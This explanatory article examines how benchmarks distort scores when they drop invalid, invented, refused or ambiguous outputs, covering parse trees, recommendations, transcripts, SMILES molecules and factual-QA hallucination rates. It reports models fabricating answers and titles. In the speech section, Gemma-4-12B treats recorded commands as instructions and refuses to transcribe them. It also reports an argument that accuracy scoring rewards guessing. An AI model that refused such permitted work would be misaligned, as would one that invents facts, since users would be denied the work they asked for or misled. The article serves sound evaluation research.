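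Another possible explanation is that parts of invalid trees earned credit. Bai and colleagues write that they give zero to "invalid constituents", which could mean whole trees or only the broken phrases within them. In one of their examples, a sentence about China's orders for polyethylene, a model put "had been putting" under a single verb tag that should cover one word. The other phrases in that tree could still be compared with the reference. If only the faulty phrase scored zero, an invalid tree would lower the score much less than a missing one. Bai and colleagues do not say which rule their script applies.

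It is also unclear how invalid trees relate to hallucinated ones. In the zero-shot condition, the three types of hallucination add up to 41.0% of trees, and the invalid rates of the six test sets average 40.8%. In the five-shot condition, the figures are 34.9% and 34.5%. The similar totals suggest these are largely the same trees, but two groups of similar size can contain different trees. A tree with balanced brackets and one altered word is hallucinated but not structurally broken, and standard evalb would skip it. If the modified script gives zero only to structurally broken trees, some hallucinated output may be missing even from the overall F1.

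### When more valid trees lower the score

When only valid outputs are scored, a method that turns failed outputs into usable parse trees adds sentences to the scored set, and those sentences are probably harder. Geng, Döner and colleagues (2024) encountered this when they tested such a method in *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access*.

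Constrained decoding prevents invalid output while a language model is writing. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software rules out the tokens that would break a given grammar, such as a closing bracket with nothing to close, and the next token comes from the rest. This requires access to the probabilities, which companies usually do not provide in full for their commercial models. Geng and colleagues therefore had a commercial model write a draft without constraints and a small open model, LLaMA-7B, rewrite it under the grammar, a method they call SketchGCD.

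They used only the shortest quarter of the Penn Treebank's test sentences because models made so many errors on longer ones, and evalb scored only the valid trees:

| Model | Valid-only F1, before → after SketchGCD | Valid trees, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.9 → 71.5 | 86.0% → 92.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61.2 → 62.1 | 76.9% → 81.5% |
| Claude 2.1 | 67.7 → 66.9 | 62.6% → 68.7% |
| Claude-instant 1.2 | 64.7 → 61.6 | 56.6% → 67.8% |

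The share of valid trees rose for all four models, but F1 fell for three. The same happened with two of the three open Llama 2 models that generated their output directly under the constraints. For the largest of them, F1 fell from 41.2 to 37.6 while the share of valid trees rose from 40.4% to 47.6%. A reader who looked only at F1 would conclude that the method does nothing or slightly hurts performance.

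Geng and colleagues attribute the drops in score to the harder sentences newly included in the score. They warn that a weak model can look better than a strong one by producing valid trees only for simple sentences, a point they credit to Deutsch, Upadhyay and Roth (2019), who developed a general method of constrained decoding. This explanation fits Roark's finding that the sentences a weak parser completes are easier, but the small model may also have made some good drafts worse. Scoring both versions on the sentences whose drafts were already valid would separate the two effects, but the paper does not include that comparison. The drops are also small relative to the margins of error. Claude-instant's 3.1-point drop is the largest among the commercial models, and even its 95% intervals before and after overlap.

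Counting the failed outputs would probably also reverse the order of two models in the table. Claude 2.1 scores higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo on valid trees, 67.7 to 61.2, but produced far fewer of them. Multiplying each F1 by the share of valid trees, a rough calculation that Geng and colleagues do not make, gives 42.4 for Claude 2.1 and 47.1 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. This overstates the penalty, because missing trees lower the recall of a pooled score but not its precision. Multiplying only recall by the share of valid trees gives an overall F1 of about 51.3 for Claude 2.1 (from 73.1% precision and 63.1% recall before the adjustment) and about 52.5 for GPT-3.5-Turbo (from 68.2% and 55.5%). The order still reverses, but the 1.2-point gap is well within the margin of error. The adjustment also assumes that the failed sentences have as many brackets as the others. If they are longer, both scores are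 too high, and Claude 2.1's probably more so because it failed more often.

Another experiment in the same paper tested SketchGCD on a task where invalid output stays in the score. Models read a text and listed its facts as triplets, such as a painting, the relation "located in" and a museum. Each part had to come from the catalog of Wikidata, a public database. A triplet with a name outside the catalog cannot match the reference, so it lowers precision. On one of the two datasets, SketchGCD raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's F1 from 27.4 to 37.4 and Claude-instant's from 20.8 to 36.7, and all four commercial models improved on both datasets. The tasks differ in other ways, but part of the contrast with parsing surely comes from the scoring, because here removing invalid output improved the score.

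A valid output can still be wrong. Geng and colleagues give the example of a text that places the Mona Lisa in the "Musée du Louvre", which the catalog lists as "Louvre Museum". If the model starts with "Musée", it is blocked from continuing with "du Louvre" and may write "d'Orsay" instead, naming a different Paris museum. Beam search, which keeps several partial answers open, makes this error less likely.

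Constraints also miss any error that the grammar doesn't cover. The grammar in the parsing experiment enforced balanced brackets and legal labels but did not require every word of the sentence to appear. After the rewriting, unbalanced brackets in GPT-3.5-Turbo's trees fell from 9.4% to 1.9%, while missing words rose from 2.3% to 16.2%. A stricter grammar, built separately for each sentence, can require the words in their original order and let the model choose only the labels and brackets. According to Geng and colleagues, such a grammar can make every tree valid, though it is harder to write. With no failures to drop, the valid-only and full-set scores would be the same.

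### Aligning the words instead of skipping the sentence

An evaluator can also keep mismatched trees in the score by aligning the words first. Speech researchers needed this early on, because a speech recognizer gets some words wrong before the parser runs. So *SParseval*, a scoring tool for parsed speech, offers measures that align the recognizer's output with the reference transcript.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to evalb itself in *jp-evalb*. Their program first pairs up sentences, ignoring spaces, and merges neighboring ones if the parser split the text in a different place. It then pairs up the words, counting two different words as a pair if the words after them match, and compares the brackets over the paired words. It never marks a sentence as skipped or as an error, although an option reproduces evalb's original results, including the exclusions.

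jp-evalb gives full marks for precision and recall when the reference has "This ca n't be right" and the parser's output has "this can not be right", as long as the trees have the same shape. This is sensible because the difference comes from how two programs split and spell a contraction. When a parser splits "Click here To view it." into two sentences, evalb cannot score it, while jp-evalb gives a precision of 5/8 and a recall of 5/7.

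Park and colleagues assume that the two texts differ only in where words and sentences are divided. A language model's output can violate that assumption. In the tree where a model changed "84" to "81", the words after the number match, so jp-evalb's rules would pair the two numbers and give the tree full credit if its structure were right. Evalb would drop the sentence, and strict scoring on the full set would give it zero.

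Full credit is reasonable for a linguist who only wants to know whether the model analyzed the grammar correctly, but it is too generous if another program will read the number from the tree. An evaluator who aligns the words can cover both uses by also reporting how many trees changed the text. Over-generation is harder to handle because the added words don't correspond to any in the sentence. The alignment rules were not designed for a tree that repeats a phrase or continues past the end of the sentence, so its jp-evalb score would be difficult to interpret.

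## How are invented items handled when models extract, recommend, transcribe or design?

Programs can detect invented items in many kinds of output besides parse trees. They can search for an extracted phrase in the source text, look up a recommended title in a store's catalog, compare a transcript with the words a person spoke, and test whether a line of chemical notation describes a possible molecule. Deleting the items that fail these checks improves a different metric in each task.

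### Phrases and names that are not in the text

Suppose a model lists the drugs named in two medical reports, each of which names five. The figures are invented.

| Invented test | Names returned | Right | Wrong, but in the report | Not in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Report 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Across both reports, precision and recall are each 6/10, or 60%. Deleting the two names that appear in neither report raises precision to 6/8, or 75%. Recall stays at 60%, because a name absent from the report cannot match a reference list copied from it. Deleting all of Report 2 raises both precision and recall to 4/5, or 80%. An evaluator who deletes the names should also report that 20% of the returned names were invented. An evaluator who deletes Report 2 should state that coverage fell to 50%.

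A filter that searches the report for exact words can lower recall if the reference list uses different words from the report. If the report has "ASA" and the reference list has "aspirin", the filter will delete the correct answer "aspirin".

SEER, an emotion benchmark by Sampath and colleagues, also reports the share of returned phrases that do not appear word for word in the text. When models had to list the emotional phrases in a single sentence, small models had the three highest rates: 16.3% for Phi-4-mini, 15.2% for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 12.3% for LLaMA 3.2 3B.

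The benchmark's F1 appears to include these phrases, since the paper describes no step that removes them. When a model's list is longer than the reference list, each invented phrase would then add to the denominator. LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 0.487. If its invented phrases earned no credit, were spread evenly and always made its list longer than the reference list, deleting them would raise the score to about 0.487/(1 − 0.152), or 0.57. That would put it above Gemma 3 4B, which scored 0.556 with its own invented phrases included.

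Deleting a hallucinated phrase can also leave a SEER score unchanged or lower it. If a model returns fewer phrases than the reference list contains, removing one does not change the denominator. An altered phrase can earn partial credit, because the benchmark scores each match by the words the two phrases share. One reference phrase is "I would like to state my utter disgust". If a model returned "I want to state my utter disgust", the phrase would count as hallucinated, but six of its seven words match, so it would earn 2 × 6/(7 + 8), or 0.8. Deleting it would reduce that credit to zero.

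When models had to copy out the whole text and mark the phrases, hallucination rates were 5% or lower. However, Sampath and colleagues had first tested the models on simple handmade sentences and kept only those with at least 14 billion parameters for this version of the task. LLaMA 3.1 8B, for example, scored below 0.1 on the hardest of these tests. The low rates describe models chosen partly for their ability to do the task. The paper explains this selection, but a reader who sees only the rates could conclude that copying the text prevents hallucination.

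### Titles that are not in the catalog

A language model that recommends products can name ones that the store does not sell or that do not exist. Suppose it lists ten toys for a customer who later buys the fourth. Five of the ten are not in the catalog, including two of the three ranked above the toy the customer bought. Deleting those five affects three common metrics differently:

- Precision, the share of listed titles that the customer wanted, rises from 1/10 to 1/5.
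- NDCG, which gives more credit for placing a wanted title near the top, rises from 0.43 to 0.63. With one wanted title it equals 1/log₂(rank + 1), and the toy moves from fourth place to second.
- Hit rate, which records whether the list contains any wanted title, does not change. It would rise only if the evaluator also dropped customers whose lists contained no real titles.

The list shrinks from ten items to five. If the evaluator still divides by ten, counting the empty places as misses, precision stays at 10%.

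In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) found that the effect of deleting invented items depends heavily on the catalog. For about 300 users per catalog, he gave four models the user's 30 most recent choices and asked for ten recommendations. The share of recommended titles outside the catalog was 0.6–2.7% for films, 11.6–38.7% for local businesses and 49.3–61.0% for toys sold on Amazon. He hypothesizes that models saw film titles many times in training but rarely saw the names of obscure toys.

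Ravikumar does not report ranking scores, but the rates of out-of-catalog titles are enough to calculate how deleting those titles would change precision over all users. A title outside the catalog is never a right answer, so deleting these titles divides precision by the share that remains. This would multiply precision by less than 1.03 for films but by 2.0 to 2.6 for toys. It would also favor the models that invent the most titles. On toys, GPT-OSS-120B (61.0% outside the catalog) would score higher than Mistral Large (49.3%) even if it had recommended 20% fewer titles that users wanted.

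These rates depend on how a program decides that a title is in the catalog. Exact matching is too strict, because models write alternative titles or different accents. In Ravikumar's test, it found only 49.6% of the items that a human annotator had located in the catalogs. A common looser rule counts two titles as a perfect match whenever one contains all the words of the other, so a short catalog entry can match many longer titles. In a sample of toy recommendations, this rule matched 93.8% to the catalog, while the annotator matched 48.9%. An evaluator using the looser rule would delete few titles and report few hallucinations, while one using exact matching would delete many real products.

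Ravikumar instead had a language model choose among eight possible catalog entries for each title. On toys, the model's estimate of the share in the catalog was only 1.3 points below the annotator's because its errors in the two directions nearly canceled out. But it misjudged 21.8% of individual toys, so a filter based on its judgments would delete some real products and keep some invented ones.

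Other researchers avoid deletion by changing the task. In one of its approaches, *Enhance Large Language Models as Recommendation Systems with Collaborative Filtering* (2025) gives the model a set of items that the user has already rated and asks it to choose from those. Every choice then has a rating, but the model no longer has to find suitable items in a full catalog. *Beyond Utility* (2024) also uses short lists, of 20 items, but still checks for titles that match nothing in the dataset and reports their share as a separate metric, since a store could not offer them to anyone.

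### Transcripts of words that nobody said

A program calculates word error rate by lining up a transcript with the correct text, counting the wrong, missing and extra words, and dividing the total by the number of words in the correct text. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) notes that the rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. A model that gets stuck repeating a phrase can therefore have a very high rate on one recording.

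Suppose a model transcribes ten recordings of ten words each. It makes one error in each of nine recordings, then goes into a loop on the tenth and makes 200 errors.

| Treatment of the looping transcript | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| Keep it as it is | 209% |
| Keep it, but cap its rate at 100% | 19% |
| Remove it | 10% |

A lower error rate is better, so removal makes the model look almost twice as good as it does under the cap. The speech benchmark in *Roadmap towards Superhuman Speech Understanding using Large Language Models* (2024) averages only the recordings with an error rate below 100%, but it also reports their share, which it calls the completion rate. Readers can calculate the capped average from these two figures. For example, if the average error rate is 10% and the completion rate is 90%, the capped average is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100%, or 19%.

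Capping the error rate keeps a failed recording in the score, but it can hide how badly a model failed. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) tested whether models transcribe impaired speech better when the prompt describes the speaker's condition. They used 11,218 recordings and capped the error rate for each at 100%. They did this because the length of a loop of repeated text depends mainly on the maximum output length, so a few loops could outweigh improvements across thousands of good transcripts.

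They also published how the numbers of wrong, extra and missing words changed, relative to the number of words in the correct texts. Adding these three changes gives an approximate uncapped result to set beside the capped one:

| Model | Change in capped error rate | Change in all errors per 100 correct words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | +8.8 points | +64.0 |
| Voxtral-Small | +5.0 points | +22.2 |
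| MiniCPM-o Think | −0.6 points | +27.6 |

For MiniCPM-o Think, the extra information barely changed the capped measure but added more than one error for every four words by the other. The two measures are not fully comparable, because the capped one averages over recordings and the other pools all words. But nearly all of the additional errors were extra words, and the share of recordings with an error rate above 100% changed by only about one percentage point. A few very long transcripts, which the cap is meant to handle, therefore probably account for most of the increase. Failures were much more widespread for Gemma-4-12B, which often treated recorded commands as instructions to itself and refused to carry them out. Its refusal rate rose from 2.4% to about 24%.

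An evaluator who dropped those refusals as unusable output would have reached the opposite conclusion, that describing the speaker's condition in the prompt helped. Assuming each refusal had the maximum error rate of 100%, Gemma's error rate on the other recordings fell from about 40% to 34% when the prompt included that description.

Moure and colleagues count a transcript as hallucinated if its uncapped error rate is above 100%. When models received no information about the speaker, the share of hallucinated transcripts ranged from 2.6% for Voxtral-Small to 27.9% for Audio Flamingo 3. The definition is convenient but imprecise. Many of Audio Flamingo 3's transcripts exceeded the limit because the model began them with "The spoken content of the audio is", which adds many words to the transcript of a short recording. The definition also misses a fluent but entirely invented sentence with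 the same number of words as the real one, because its error rate is exactly 100%.

Word error rate also can't be calculated for recordings of silence, because it divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) therefore tests a set of silent or noisy clips separately. It counts any text produced from them as a hallucination and requires zero hallucinations for release.

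### Molecules that cannot exist

In text-to-molecule generation, a model reads a description and writes a molecule in SMILES, a notation in which ethanol is "CCO". Some strings describe no possible molecule, for example because they open a ring and never close it, and chemistry software such as RDKit cannot read them. These strings are invalid outputs rather than mismatches with the source, but a program can detect them just as easily.

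Researchers often use fingerprints, which are lists of structural features, to measure how close a generated molecule is to the correct one. The usual similarity score is the number of features the two molecules share divided by the number found in at least one of them. An invalid string has no fingerprint, so an evaluator must either score it as zero or leave it out. *Translation between Molecules and Natural Language* (2022), which introduced the model MolT5, leaves invalid strings out, as does *MolGVR* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

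Tan and colleagues list the share of valid strings beside the similarity scores for the 3,300 test descriptions in a dataset called ChEBI-20. Multiplying the two gives the full-set similarity, with zero for invalid strings. The table uses one type of fingerprint, MACCS:

| Model | Valid strings | Valid-only similarity | Full-set similarity | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 66.0% | 0.731 | 0.482 | 6.9% |
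| MolT5-base | 77.2% | 0.721 | 0.557 | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.0% | 0.920 | 0.718 | 22.0% |
| bioT5+ | 100% | 0.907 | 0.907 | 52.2% |

When only valid strings are scored, T5-base beats MolT5-base, a version with extra training on chemistry, on all three types of fingerprint. Counting invalid strings as zero reverses the order on all three. It also reverses the order of DeepSeek-R1 and bioT5+ on MACCS, and the gap between them becomes large. Tan and colleagues calculate exact matches over every description, and these rank both pairs in the same order as the scores that count invalid strings as zero. Those scores assume that every row follows Tan and colleagues' stated rule, although some of the figures may come from earlier papers. Their own system produces 99.2% valid strings and ranks first either way.

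A smaller difference in validity can have the same effect. *AtomDisc* (2025) compares models that predict the product of a chemical reaction. LLaMo has a higher MACCS similarity than UniMoT (0.918 to 0.911), but 6.2% of its strings are invalid and none of UniMoT's are. If these scores cover only valid strings, counting invalid ones as zero would lower LLaMo's score to 0.861 and put UniMoT ahead. UniMoT also has more exact matches.

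Not every paper follows this convention. *From What to Why* (2025), a paper on choosing reaction conditions, gives invalid predictions a similarity of zero. "MACCS similarity" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

Tan and colleagues also exclude strings longer than 4,096 characters, usually the result of endless repetition, because RDKit would take too long to read them. They count these strings as failures for validity and exact matches but leave them out of every other metric, including edit distance, the number of characters that would have to change to produce the right string. Very long strings would affect edit distance the most.

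### Would a finished product filter the same inventions?

The best argument for deleting invented items before scoring is that users would never see them. A store can hide titles it does not sell, and a chemist's software can reject a string it cannot parse. Scoring the raw output would then underestimate how well the product works.

This argument holds under two conditions. The filter must work without the reference answer, since a product does not have one, and cases in which the filter leaves nothing useful must still count. The first condition separates checks that look similar:

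| Task | A product could run this filter | Only an evaluator could run this one |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Delete phrases that are not in the text | Delete phrases that are not in the reference list |
| Recommendation | Delete titles that are not in the catalog | Delete titles for which the test data has no rating |
| Speech | Delete transcripts that repeat a phrase many times | Delete transcripts with an error rate above 100% |
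| Molecules | Reject strings that RDKit cannot read | Keep whichever of five attempts is closest to the right molecule |

The removal rule in the 2024 speech benchmark does not meet this condition, because it relies on an error rate, which can't be calculated without the correct text. A filter for repeated phrases would catch some of the same transcripts, but it would miss a short invented sentence and might remove a recording of someone who actually repeated a phrase.

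*MolGVR* includes both types of selection. Its main results come from a process that a product could use. A language model turns the description into requirements, such as two carboxylic acid groups, and a program checks the molecule against them. A second model then tries once to correct any molecule that fails. The system's exact-match rate of 58.2% counts every description in the denominator, so it is a fair measure of what a user would get from one attempt. In a separate test with five attempts, the evaluation software picks the best one by comparing them with the right molecule. That result shows how often a good answer is among the five, which a chemist would still have to identify.

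The second condition determines how much credit the filter deserves. In the example of ten recordings, a product that detected the loop could show the user a blank transcript. All ten words would then be missing, so that recording's error rate would be 100%, and the filter would lower the average from 209% to 19%. No product would achieve the 10% average that comes from removing the recording.

For recommendations, the result depends on how the store handles the places left empty by invented titles. It could show a shorter list or ask the model for more titles. If later titles were as likely to exist as the first ten, the models in Ravikumar's test would need to produce about 20 to 26 toys to fill a list of ten. A fair test of a store that asks for more would generate the extra titles and score the list the customer sees. The recommender in *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based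 Recommender Systems* (2025) instead prevents inventions by allowing the model to write only titles in the catalog, so a poor choice is a real product that the customer doesn't want and counts as an ordinary miss.

A filter may also be feasible but work badly. Ravikumar asked the models how confident they were in each recommendation and tested whether a store could use a confidence threshold to remove invented titles. Across four thresholds, the hallucination rate changed by at most 1.65 points. The models' average confidence was between 67 and 86 out of 100 on every catalog, whether nearly all of their titles existed or fewer than half did. A score calculated after deleting titles that aren't in the catalog therefore doesn't describe a product that relies on the model's confidence.

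## How do refusals and unclear verdicts change measured hallucination rates?

A program can check a product title against a catalog, but a person or an LLM judge has to decide whether a free-form answer is true. Some replies are hard to classify because the model says it doesn't know, refuses on safety grounds, or writes something that leaves the judge undecided. An evaluator can count these replies as hallucinated, count them as not hallucinated, or leave them out, and the choice can change the measured hallucination rate severalfold.

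### Three denominators for the same answers

Suppose a model receives 1,000 factual questions. It answers 600 correctly and 80 incorrectly, and it declines the other 320. If every incorrect answer counts as a hallucination, the hallucination rate is:

- 80/1,000, or 8%, of all questions
- 80/680, or about 12%, of attempted questions
- 80/400, or 20%, of questions not answered correctly

The hallucination rate over all questions shows how often asking a question will lead to a false answer. Someone who already has an answer and is deciding whether to trust it needs the rate over attempted questions. The rate over questions not answered correctly shows how often the model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one, so it measures how readily the model declines to answer more than how much it knows.

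These rates can disagree about which model is best. Each of the three invented models below has the lowest rate on one of them:

| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 80 | 320 | 8% | 11.8% | 20% |
| B | 900 | 90 | 10 | 9% | 9.1% | 90% |
| C | 100 | 100 | 800 | 10% | 50% | 11.1% |

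Model B answers by far the most questions correctly. Its 90% rate looks alarming because it covers only the 100 questions the model didn't answer correctly, and 90 of those were wrong answers. Half of Model C's answers are wrong, but its rate looks low because it declines to answer so often.

The rate over questions not answered correctly can rise when a model improves. If Model A learned the answers to 220 of the questions it now declines, it would have 820 right answers, 80 wrong answers and 100 abstentions. Its rate would rise from 20% to 44%, although its number of wrong answers would not change.

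The ranking of real models also depends on which questions the hallucination rate covers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports four models' accuracy on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, and their scores when each wrong answer loses one point. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 71% of questions and wrong on 28%, so it declined about 1%. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 37%, wrong on 30%, and declined about 33%. Gemini therefore has the lower hallucination rate over all questions (28% versus 30%) and over attempted questions (28% versus 45%), but a much higher rate over questions not answered correctly (97% versus 48%).

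### How well-known measures treat a missing answer

Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They grade each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, then report the share of all questions and the share of attempted questions that a model got right. They also report the harmonic mean of the two shares as an F-score, which equals twice the number of right answers divided by the sum of all questions and attempted questions. This has the same form as the F1 for parse trees, so here too a guess raises the score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For example, a model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right.

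Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced *FActScore* to evaluate longer texts. They had models write biographies, then split each one into short factual statements and checked these against Wikipedia. The score is the average share of supported statements per biography. It excludes people the model declined to write about, so the paper lists the response rate next to the score. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and responded for 85.8% of people. Counting each missing biography as zero would lower its score to about 50%. This adjusted score is a fair measure of how much supported material a user receives, but it is a harsh measure of truthfulness because a refusal contains no false statements.

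The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported material when they summarize a document. In its original version, models received about 1,000 short documents, and Vectara calculated every hallucination rate on the 831 that all of the models had summarized. With this common-subset method, one model's refusal removes a document for all of them. Vectara listed each model's answer rate in a separate column. It attributed the refusals to content restrictions, so the remaining documents probably include fewer on sensitive subjects.

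On some tests, abstaining is the only correct response. *PhantomBench* (2026) contains questions about concepts that do not exist and defines the hallucination rate as the share of all queries on which the model doesn't abstain. Dividing by attempted questions would be useless because every model that attempted at least one would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 factual questions run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is the easiest to misread because it covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

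GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% is the share of false answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all questions. Multiplying this rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions with a false answer. At a rate of 59%, a model that was right on 60% of questions would give false answers to 0.59 × 40%, or about 24%, of the test, and one that was right on 80% would give false answers to about 12%. A model with half the hallucination rate but an accuracy of only 30% would give false answers to about 21%, so it could mislead users more often than the model with 80% accuracy. This matters for GPT-6.2 Astra because it had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the test.

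When accuracy holds steady, a drop in this rate means fewer false answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy, so the share of all questions with a false answer must have fallen by at least 44%.

### Verdicts that the judge could not reach

So far, every reply has been right, wrong or an abstention. The 2026 preprint *The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks* examines what happens when an LLM judge cannot sort replies so neatly. Five models answered 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, which produced 3,950 replies. Besides the replies that the judge could classify, the preprint distinguishes:

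- epistemic abstentions, in which the model says that it doesn't know
- policy refusals, in which the model declines because of a rule about what it may discuss
- ambiguous replies, on which the judge gives no clear verdict

Depending on how these were treated, the hallucination rate for the same replies was anywhere from 8.9% to 31.3%.

The entire range from 8.9% to 31.3% appears to come from the judge's ambiguous verdicts, which made up 22.4% of replies, exactly the gap between the two figures. The figures are therefore worst-case bounds, with every ambiguous reply counted as clean in the low one and as a hallucination in the high one. Abstentions and refusals must have affected both figures equally. An evaluator who dropped the ambiguous replies would report 8.9/77.6, or about 11.5%.

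Three people examined 100 of the ambiguous replies and judged 77 to be hallucinations that the LLM judge had missed. If the same share holds for all the ambiguous replies, the overall rate is about 26.1% (8.9% + 0.77 × 22.4%), and dropping these replies would hide more than half of the hallucinations. The verdicts were not missing at random, since by these figures hallucinations were nearly seven times as common among the ambiguous replies (77%) as among the others (11.5%).

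The preprint calls 26.1% the "ground-truth" rate, which is too strong. Only 100 of the roughly 885 ambiguous replies were checked, and sampling error alone puts the share of hallucinations among the ambiguous replies between roughly 68% and 84%, and the overall rate between about 24% and 28%. The sample was also stratified, or drawn separately from several groups of replies. If those groups were not sampled in proportion to their size, the 77% needs reweighting before it can describe all the ambiguous replies. Most importantly, the 26.1% was calculated as if all of the judge's clear verdicts were correct. If the judge also confidently cleared some false answers, checking only the ambiguous replies would not reveal it.

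A second judge, Claude, found 13.7% of the replies ambiguous. Ambiguity also varied by model, affecting 34% of replies from Llama 70B but only 12.5% from Claude-Sonnet. Across two judges and three scoring rules, GPT-4o's hallucination rate ranged from 7.2% to 27.8% and Llama 70B's from 9.8% to 43.8%. The models' ranking changed five times across these six combinations.

The preprint describes the uneven ambiguity as a bias in benchmark rankings, and its direction depends on the scoring rule. The hallucination rates for Llama 70B and GPT-4o differ by 2.6 points when ambiguous replies are counted as clean and by 16 points when they are counted as hallucinations. If most of Llama's ambiguous replies were hallucinations, as the human sample suggests, then counting them as clean favors Llama. Counting them all as hallucinations would be unfair to Llama only if its ambiguous replies were accurate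 more often than those of other models.

### Judges also disagree about clear cases

A judge that always returns a verdict can still give an unreliable rate. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five LLM judges graded 200 answers from each of two small models acting as dental hygiene coaches. The lowest rate of flagged hallucinations was 3.5%, from Granite-4.2-30B grading Granite-4.1-8B, and the highest was 39%, from GPT-6.1 Sol grading Qwen3-8B. These two rates cover different sets of answers, but the judges also disagreed about individual answers. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 answers that no other judge flagged. Of the 400 answers, Granite-4.2-30B passed 79 that at least two other judges flagged. Without expert grades, nobody can tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol caught hallucinations that the other judges missed or flagged acceptable answers.

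Benchmarks disagree partly because they define hallucination differently. *HalluScore* (2026) instructs its annotators to label a cautious answer as no hallucination. They give the same label to an answer that is right overall but contains some inaccurate details, and record the inaccurate passage separately. Two benchmarks could therefore use the same denominator and still report different rates for the same answers.

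Helmholtz HZI's *Score Calculation* describes a test of 57 models on 200 made-up species names. The best models produced moderate or extensive hallucinations in 0–0.5% of replies, and the worst in about 65%. Counting replies that gave only a limited answer about a nonexistent species as partial hallucinations changes the range to roughly 0.5% to 92%.

### When the judge declines to grade

An LLM judge can refuse to give a verdict. In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent 1,000 COVID-19 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each request asked which of two passages better answered a question. Sonnet returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 replies that the parser could not read.

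A harness that didn't recognize refusals would combine the last two groups and report that 41.7% of Sonnet's replies had the wrong format. The correct figure is 22.4%, or 168 of the 751 requests that Sonnet attempted. Each company's service labels refusals differently, so software that checks only for Anthropic's label will record a refusal rate of zero for Google's models and treat their refusals as some other kind of failure.

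Bellibatlu and colleagues compare a judge's verdicts under two wordings of an instruction. They count an unreadable reply as a disagreement, because the judge finished a reply, but they exclude refusals, because the judge never reached a verdict. Treating "refused" as a third kind of verdict would be worse, since a judge that refused everything would look perfectly consistent. They also report how often a judge refused under only one wording, to show what the exclusion leaves out.

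The same problem would affect a hallucination rate. If a judge declines to grade 25% of a model's answers and flags 10% of the rest as hallucinations, the reported rate would be 10%, but the rate over all answers could be anywhere from 7.5% to 32.5%. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that the lost items are likely to be the most sensitive ones. In a medical test, hallucinations in those answers may also do the most harm.

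### An early example from a medical exam

One of the first widely discussed tests of ChatGPT reported its results both ways. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, gave the model questions from the three parts of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. They called an answer indeterminate if it did not match any of the answer choices or if the model concluded that it lacked enough information. When they asked the questions in open-ended form, the accuracy was:

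| Part of the exam | Indeterminate answers removed | Indeterminate answers included |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 75.0% | 45.4% |
| Step 2 CK | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Step 3 | 68.8% | 61.5% |

The passing mark is about 60%. ChatGPT scored above it on all three parts when indeterminate answers were removed, but only on Step 3 when they were included. Dividing the two scores shows that about 40% of its Step 1 answers were indeterminate, against 11–12% on the other two parts. Step 1 was therefore its best part when those answers were removed and its worst when they were included. A human candidate gets no credit for an unanswered question, so the lower scores are closer to how the exam works. The paper printed both sets of scores, so readers could choose between them.

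### Does counting abstentions as wrong reward guessing?

Including the indeterminate answers prevents ChatGPT from improving its score by not answering. But if "I don't know" scores the same as a false answer, a model can't lower its score by making something up instead. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang made this argument in a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and later in *Nature*.

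Kalai and colleagues argue that common scoring rules encourage models to guess. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing is always the best strategy. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, so over time they favor models that guess. Of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

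On SimpleQA, ranking by accuracy puts OpenAI's o4-mini slightly ahead of GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini is less reliable. It answers almost every question and gets about three-quarters of them wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

Their experiment tested whether accuracy would also discourage a developer from adopting a safeguard. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then checked whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The shares of wrong answers here are calculated from the published scores:

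| Model | Accuracy, without → with the check | Wrong answers, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

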